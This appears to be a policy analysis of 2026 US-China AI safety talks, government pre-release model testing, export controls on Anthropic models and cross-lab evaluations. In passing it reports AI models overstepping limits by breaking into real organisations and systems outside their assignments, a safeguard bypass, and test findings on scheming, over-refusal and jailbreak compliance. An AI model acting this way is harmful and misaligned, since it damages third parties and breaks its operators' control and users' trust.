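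Both governments also set limits on the dialogue after announcing it. Trump said the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Beijing, Guo said China wanted to keep talking to Washington but regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

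### What each side said about Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described what he wanted from the next round and said the two countries also expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the first time a senior official on either side had publicly mentioned pre-deployment testing in the 2026 talks, and Bessent described it as an expectation, not an agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that Beijing's summary of the September agreement did not list testing.

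Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

Bessent made a more specific announcement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Taken literally, the first statement would cover a drone picking a single target, while the statements about "major" actions and operations might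 cover only the order to start a war.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included the Shenzhen understanding in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The understanding covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Xi's published words are consistent with Bessent's description but don't confirm it, because a general wish to keep AI under human control does not necessarily commit any military to anything.

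Bessent also had a reason to present the conversation as important. The administration had said in advance that the trip would produce no tariff agreements, and he listed the understanding among the trip's major achievements. He may have accurately reported a real exchange but made the understanding sound firmer than it was.

### How a counterpart should interpret the differences

A government that publishes a promise constrains itself somewhat, because its own officials and foreign critics can quote the promise back. A promise that only the other side reports does not have this effect. It is therefore safest to assume that the two governments have committed themselves only to what appears in both written accounts. In 2026, both accounts include a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a channel for incidents. They do not both include the protocol on non-state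 actors, the exchange of testing practices or the rule on military decisions, which come from Bessent's public remarks.

Beijing may have omitted a proposal because it rejected it, because it accepted it privately but wanted to be free to drop it, or because its one-page list of eight outcomes left little room for detail. A diplomat can distinguish between these explanations by proposing a sentence on the omitted point for the next joint text. If Beijing agreed to the military rule in Shenzhen, it should have little objection to writing it down in Miami in December.

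The two names for the dialogue are less informative. Trump seems to use "super intelligence" as another word for AI, so the scope is probably the same under either name. The names would matter if Washington later argued that a fault in a system such as a simple targeting program was not an "SI incident". The disagreement also shows that Beijing will decline to follow an American request in its own documents without making a public issue of it. That is some evidence of China's diplomatic manners, but very little evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

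### How far cooperation has gone

| Level of cooperation | Promise | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | In both governments' written accounts | Officials met in New York, presidents in Shenzhen |
| Exchanging testing practices | An expectation in Bessent's speech | No public report of an exchange |
| Reporting incidents | In both governments' written accounts | No public threshold, staffing or procedure |
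| Testing each other's models | None | No public report of a joint test |

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes, and neither has said whether the presidents' conversation two days later counted. China's Commerce Ministry did give an exact date for the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

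The two governments have probably not exchanged testing practices. They could have done so without announcing it, but Bessent has publicised every step he could present as progress, and he would have had good reason to mention this one on his return.

American testers can already examine many Chinese models without an agreement, because Chinese companies publish the weights for anyone to download. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, published tests of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Chinese testers can examine open American models in the same way, but they can't download the most advanced American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers and do not offer in China. The United States would therefore give up more than China if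 each side opened its best models to the other.

### When a government would report an incident

The channel will be useful only if a government is willing to admit that one of its country's AI systems has gone wrong. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. It is hard to say whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning if the service had been Chinese.

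Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent built by a Chinese company accidentally breaks into an American hospital network. If Beijing reports the intrusion and Washington believes the report, Beijing loses 4 in embarrassment and disclosed secrets. If Beijing stays silent and Washington traces the intrusion, Washington treats it as an attack and Beijing loses 20. If the probability of tracing is p, Beijing's expected loss from silence is 20p. Reporting is therefore better for Beijing only if 20p > 4, or p is above 20 per cent.

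Washington might not believe the report, however, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim an accident. If Washington believes such reports only half the time, reporting has an expected loss of 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14, and Beijing gains from it only if p is above 70 per cent. Without credible evidence, states would therefore use the channel mainly to report incidents that the other side was about to discover anyway. Those reports would still be useful, because such incidents are the most likely to cause a panic. The sender could make its warnings more believable by sharing logs of what the agent did, but logs also reveal how the system works.

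Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. He points to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, which agreed in 1971, eight years after setting up their direct link, on what to report, including any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only on their own link. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that the details would follow in the coming days.

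Beijing has also closed channels in protest. It cancelled several military contacts after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. A channel that either side can close in protest is least reliable in a crisis, when both sides need it most. Xi's decision to discuss AI safety in Shenzhen on the day the data-centre rule took effect is modest evidence that Beijing values these talks enough to keep them separate from the chip dispute.

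### Why joint testing is hard between rivals

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do in the wrong hands. In a cyber test, for example, testers might give a model a simulated company network and record how many steps of a break-in it completes unaided. The developer uses the result to decide which safeguards to add. A rival that sees the same result learns how well the model could attack the rival's own networks.

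A low score is also awkward, because the rival learns that it is ahead and can bargain harder. A government may therefore refuse a test to hide either a strong model or a weak one, and it may also refuse out of ordinary secrecy. This means the rival can't assume the worst from a refusal, the way buyers in many markets do when a seller won't allow an inspection.

Revealing the contents of a safety test can do as much damage as revealing a model's score. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon must cover the steps that hold real weapon-makers back, so the list of questions is a guide to those steps. Testers also find ways to get the best performance from a model, using better instructions, tools and repeated attempts, and a rival could use these techniques to make its own models more capable. They test safeguards by looking for ways around them, and a list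 of methods that work would help an attacker. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train its model to pass.

Direct access also creates a risk of copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies, according to The Business Times. A thorough safety test may need many thousands of answers, so the side whose model is being tested would find it hard to tell testing from distillation.

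In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan to compare ways of checking a treaty limit. They could measure the force of an explosion without learning how the bomb worked. AI testers have no comparable measurement, because the answers that show what a model can do would also help someone copy it.

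To reduce the exposure, the two governments could report only whether a model passed an agreed threshold, although even that would reveal something, and the other side would have to trust the answer. They could practise together on a model that anyone can download, which would reveal no new capability and would show whether their testers get the same results. They could also exchange procedures, such as how long testing should last and who can stop a release, without sharing test questions. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details. He warned that distrust could slow even these.

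A country should share a testing method if doing so protects it by more than the advantage it gives a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident with a Chinese model would do 100 units of harm to the United States, and that sharing a method would reduce the chance of one from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Sharing would then reduce the expected harm by 2 units, so the United States should share the method if the advantage it gives China's AI programme is worth less than that. General procedures will often meet this condition, but the best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities probably won't.

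### Whether to seek binding terms

American specialists disagree about what the talks should aim for. Experts at Brookings favour a practical approach, reducing risks without binding limits on what either country may build. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion of possible next steps that Brookings hosted in October 2026. Under the Brookings approach, each side gains from a warning or a better test even if the other cheats elsewhere. But it does nothing to slow a race that both governments may come to regret.

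Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours negotiated constraints. Unlike a hotline, a constraint can change what developers do, and Washington may get better terms while it is ahead. Bessent's remarks in May, reported by Lawder, offer some support for this, since he thought Beijing had agreed to talk because of the American lead. But each side would need to verify the other's compliance, and the leading country would have to give up some of the advantage that got it the deal.

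The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, wants Washington to talk to Beijing but sign no agreement. In its view, an agreement might bind American companies, because their lawyers and American courts would take it seriously, while Chinese compliance went unobserved. The objection is that officials who have ruled out any commitment can offer only cheap talk. Such talk can still clear up misunderstandings, but it gives Beijing less reason to reveal anything in return.

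The Trump administration's position is closest to R Street's. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The September agreement fits this position because a government can hold a dialogue and answer calls without accepting any limit on its developers.

Chinese officials speak more warmly of governance, but they have not publicly offered Washington binding limits either. Guo called dialogue with the United States a pathway towards "AI for good and for all", in Xinhua's translation. But when American technology leaders called in September for the industry to slow down, his ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". Beijing may want a say in the rules but suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead, which would help reconcile the two statements.

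Chinese scholars place more weight on carrying out what the presidents have agreed. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. A second Fudan commentary (2026) said the long-term prospects for AI cooperation "remain promising". Wu Xinbo, also of Fudan, told Global Times after Shenzhen that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the United States must also deal with "the negative factors it has introduced", meaning the new chip rule.

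He's demand echoes the complaint that China's delegation made in Geneva in 2024, and it exposes a problem for binding terms. By keeping export controls out of the AI talks, Washington has protected the talks from the dispute over chips, but it has also excluded the main thing it could offer Beijing in exchange for a limit on AI development. A binding limit would almost certainly need such a trade, while warnings and testing procedures may not, because each side benefits from them directly.

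## Developers and governments: who may test a model before release

American and British officials who want to examine American models face a milder problem than Washington and Beijing do with each other, since most developers say they welcome outside testing. The officials have still had to bargain over almost every term of access. In September 2026 the White House asked two developers to withhold their newest models from British testers until American testers had examined them.

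### From Bletchley to the first agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, several governments and leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing new models before release. The agreement was voluntary and did not specify when a developer should hand over a model, how long testers could keep it, or what should happen if they found a danger. Britain gave the work to what is now its AI Security Institute, and the United States announced a similar body in the Commerce Department.

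Developers were soon falling behind on the access they had promised. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that they wanted to know how long the British tests would take and how the institute would handle any risks it found. Nothing obliged them to delay a release. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not given the institute their latest models before release, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception. The companies may have been stalling, but they were also dealing with a new institute whose procedures they did not yet know.

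In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, though the testers had limited time.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and again in 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Its core work stayed largely the same after the first renaming, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new agreements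 also permit tests in classified settings, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

### The terms of a test

Two developers can both promise pre-release access and give testers very different things.

| Term | Why testers want more | Why developers want to give less |
|---|---|---|
| How early | Findings can still change the model | An unfinished model may differ from the product |
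| Which version | The test should cover what customers will get | The final version may exist only days before launch |
| Safeguards off | Testers can see what the model is able to do | An unprotected model is dangerous if it leaks |
| How long | More attempts find rarer failures | Delay costs sales |
| Who may publish | The public can hold the developer to the findings | Publicity may be bad, and details may help attackers |
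| Effect of a bad result | Otherwise the test may change nothing | The government would gain a veto |

A developer can grant all the access it promised and still make the test nearly useless by limiting testers' time. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 50, testers have about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing this at least once in ten attempts, and about an 87 per cent chance in 100. Testers given only an afternoon will therefore usually report finding nothing.

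When a model with its safeguards on refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or the safeguards stopped it. They need to test it with the safeguards off to measure its ability, and again with them on to see whether an attacker could get round them.

A tester can find out how serious an offer is by asking for more and then removing the developer's stated reason for refusing. If the developer will not hand over an unprotected version because it might leak, the tester can offer to work on the developer's own machines. If the developer fears a late launch, the tester can offer to start sooner on an unfinished version. A developer that still refuses has probably not given its real reason, which may be fear of the result. This commitment test requires very little of the tester. A single refusal is weaker evidence, because a developer can have several honest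 reasons at once.

By these standards Britain has had good access to some models. Its institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first released to only about 50 organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. OpenAI let the institute test an early version of GPT-6 Astra before release and, according to the institute's report of 28 September, switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The institute was also able to publish an unflattering finding, that the model sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment in simulations. But the report came out more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the first customers could not read it before they started using the model.

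### The executive order of June 2026

The White House began to consider a formal role in testing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. An early draft of Trump's executive order would have made testing mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines before sale, but the May draft already ruled out such licensing, according to Tech Policy Press. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump dropped plans to sign that draft because he worried it would weaken the American lead over China.

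The two sides also bargained over how long the government could have a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed an order on 2 June that allowed up to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get access next. The order says its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

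The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public launch, though press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer can satisfy it by giving the government two days with a model. The order doesn't specify what should happen if a test goes badly.

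On 4 August White House staff presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, describes some of its contents. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final one, which makes the test more accurate but leaves less time to act on the results.

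The framework also leaves out open models. A developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model kept on the developer's own servers. The exclusion is easier to defend if the most dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because they could help attackers, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on timing, confidentiality and eligibility, because outsiders need to see those rules to tell whether a developer has done what it agreed to do.

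The American centre also publishes less. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that the centre might lose its freedom to share findings. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing its regular safety assessments and had no permanent leader. Developers may still be giving its testers excellent access, but the public can no longer judge that access from the testers' findings.

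### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took a much stronger measure. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public model with added cybersecurity safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

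Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately that it needs a licence if a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

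Both grounds are open to doubt. Commerce had not treated access to a model as an export before, and the Bureau had advised in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights. Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible, but the essay answers that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

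The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Officials believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's statement in NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says an American company had warned the government that the method gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Anthropic said it had examined a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses of a kind that other available models share. A person close to the company also said the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That person had an obvious interest in saying so, though officials could have approved the model in good faith and learned of the bypass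 later.

Washington loosened the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, ending a threat that had lasted 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the withdrawal letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. These promises have no reported end date. Commerce kept the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed.

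The letter was strangely broad for a response to the bypass alone. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. The letter may have been rushed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter may also have been meant to gain leverage over Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

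In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. A feud with Anthropic can't explain the request to OpenAI, so the best explanation for both episodes seems to be security worries, followed by an improvised attempt to control early access. The administration was not united behind that attempt. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access would undercut the president's strategy.

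In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That may be formally true, but after June any developer that refused such a request knew that the Commerce Department could cut off its foreign customers within a day. Anthropic's experience also suggested that cooperating with government testers before a launch would not prevent such a cutoff.

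### Britain's access through Washington

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to selected American organisations but not to Britain's institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

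Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who told Politico that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not always prevented the institute from testing models before release, since it had tested Astra.

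The White House asked to test models first, but it didn't ask for a ban on testing by others. A long American review would bring the request closer to a ban. If a developer plans to give a model to partners in 30 days and the American review takes all 30, British testers can't start before the partners get the model.

Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the request forced the developers to disappoint either a trusted tester or the White House. No law required them to comply, but they had just seen the Commerce Department block all foreign access to two models, and Britain could not threaten anything comparable.

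The US government changed its position within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

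The official's explanation matches the order's concern with protecting American systems first, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the request. The request could still have been a rebuff to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was promoting the institute at the United Nations that week while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Whatever the motive, Britain learned that an American developer's promise of access depends partly on Washington's consent. There is no report of what, if anything, Britain offered in return for the reversal.

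### Where institutes agree on methods

Government institutes have found it easier to agree on how to test than on who may test. The United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan, the European Union and several other governments formed an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, including how they handled fraud and cyber tasks.

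In these exercises, the institutes tested whether different teams, given the same model and instructions, would get the same result. Small choices, such as how many attempts the model gets or how a grader treats a half-finished answer, can change a score. If two governments agree on these choices in advance, neither can easily dismiss the other's findings as the product of a bad test.

The exercises are weak evidence that governments would share secrets. They used a downloadable model, so no developer had to grant access, and the tasks left out the most sensitive weapons details. Having a shared method also doesn't give any institute the right to use it, as Britain discovered in September 2026.

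### Halted evaluations and outside auditors

Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A developer that wanted to escape scrutiny could also stop external tests and cite safety. In Anthropic's case, the break-ins came first and the company disclosed them itself, which makes its stated reason credible. The terms for resuming tests would give better evidence. A developer worried about containment should tighten the testers' network access but give them as much time as before and an equally capable version of the model. If it cut those as well, it would be using the accident to take back concessions.

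In October, CAISSI and two other American agencies published voluntary guidance on such incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance says developers should use independent auditors and resume evaluations only if their senior leadership accepts the risk. It therefore lets the company decide whether to restart and gives testers no right to object.

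Outside auditors are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Unlike a government tester, such an auditor checks whether a company's controls work and need not measure everything a model can do.

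The administration has not specified how it will monitor such pacts, according to Head Topics, so the Accord binds its signatories only loosely. Each company's own reports are therefore likely to be the main evidence of compliance for some time.

OpenAI gave one such report in November, when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators and said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised the evaluators access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which is deeper access than a short test through a customer's interface gives. But the agreements can't show how much the Accord added, because OpenAI had other reasons to act. California had just sued the company over loss of control of its models, and the company had already pledged to match Anthropic's offer to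 host embedded evaluators.

### Access that the law can compel

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it does not depend on such promises for models sold in the European Union. It can request documents by a deadline and fine a developer that ignores the request or gives misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

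| Authority | How it obtains access | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | None |
| US government | Voluntary agreements and framework | No licensing under the June order, but Commerce has claimed power over foreign access |
| European Commission | Voluntary cooperation, or demands backed by fines | Can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

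The Commission's powers are less useful before a launch. The Act does not require a developer to obtain approval first, and a model that only American organisations can use, such as Mythos 5.1 in September, probably falls outside the Act. A developer can also answer a formal request narrowly, whereas one that trusted its testers might volunteer an unexpected problem. That is a reason for the Commission to seek cooperation first and use its legal powers only when a developer refuses.

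It is hard to tell how much the threat of compulsion has changed what developers offer voluntarily. The 2024 agreements came after President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, so they don't clearly show what developers would offer without pressure. The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the White House might require clearance for new models. But companies and officials must have begun negotiating them earlier, and alarm over Mythos gave both sides a reason to want more testing. On 2 June, OpenAI went further than the government by calling for mandatory tests. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial, because large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

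The June restriction is the clearest case. Anthropic made specific promises about future releases while the Commerce Department was blocking two of its models, and the department lifted the block after it made them. The pressure won cooperation for the US government, but it also gave Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to put Britain second. European fines will provide another comparison. If developers begin offering the Commission's experts unprotected models before any formal request, and make no similar offer to institutes without legal powers, the threat of a fine will be the most likely reason.

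## AI developers testing and matching one another

OpenAI and Anthropic can examine each other's unreleased models only by consent, because neither can fine the other or block its exports. They compete for the same customers, and each would gain if only the other slowed down. Even so, they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, and in September 2026 both promised to let outsiders observe how they build new models.

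### The cross-tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the ordinary APIs that they sell to software developers. Each also relaxed some of the external filters that block harmful requests, because the filters would have interrupted the tests.

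Neither company let the other test an unreleased model. OpenAI (2025) describes the exercise as covering publicly released models, and its next flagship, GPT-5, came out after the testing ended. Anthropic also could not run tests that require a model's private reasoning text, the notes some models write before they answer. It left out OpenAI's o3-pro because its testing tools did not work well with that model.

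In Anthropic's most laborious test, a version of Claude acted as an automated auditor, playing users in long simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude graded about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who wanted drug recipes or advice on planning attacks, in most cases after a simple request. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most tests. But it refused harmless requests more often, in about 4 per cent of some deliberately extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

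OpenAI's findings were also mixed. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Claude models did well on instruction hierarchy, which means obeying a developer's rules when a user tries to override them. Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming. In a test for made-up facts, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

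Anthropic reported that a rival's model matched its own on Anthropic's tests. This finding hurt its sales pitch, which makes the report more believable. The companies also showed each other their results before publishing on the same day, 27 August, so each knew that the other could answer an unfair report with one of its own. But each company gave up little. Any customer could have run many of these tests, so the companies gave each other only looser filters and some help in avoiding errors. The exercise shows that the two could work together on models already on sale, but it provides very little evidence about whether either would show a rival an unreleased model.

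### Cutting off commercial access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July, after the tests and four weeks before the reports came out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's engineers had also been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* explains that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products.

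OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said the decision was disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but these are hard to separate from product research. A test of whether Claude will write malicious code also measures how well it writes code, which an engineer can use to improve a competing model. The company granting access therefore has considerable room to decide what counts as a safety test.

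The companies published their reports despite the quarrel, which suggests that they could keep safety work separate from a commercial dispute. But they had already finished the tests by then, and cancelling publication would have embarrassed both. A quarrel in the first week of testing would have been a harder trial of their cooperation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies often include an exit clause tied to what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has had one since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements". If it does so, it promises to confirm that the risks have changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards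 at a more protective level.

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It widened the policy's exit clause in two later versions.

| Policy | What releases the company | What it still promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI recklessly | To consult government authorities first and, as far as possible, make its case in public |
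| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The four steps above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | To publish safety plans and risk reports |

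The February 2026 version dropped the original promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer halt development if it lacked a significant lead. This condition differs from the earlier ones because a careful competitor that catches up releases Anthropic from pausing just as a reckless one does. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so such a rule would bind at most one developer even if all of them adopted it, and none in a close race.

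OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect. If every developer followed the same clause, none could weaken its safeguards until another had. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the clause may change.

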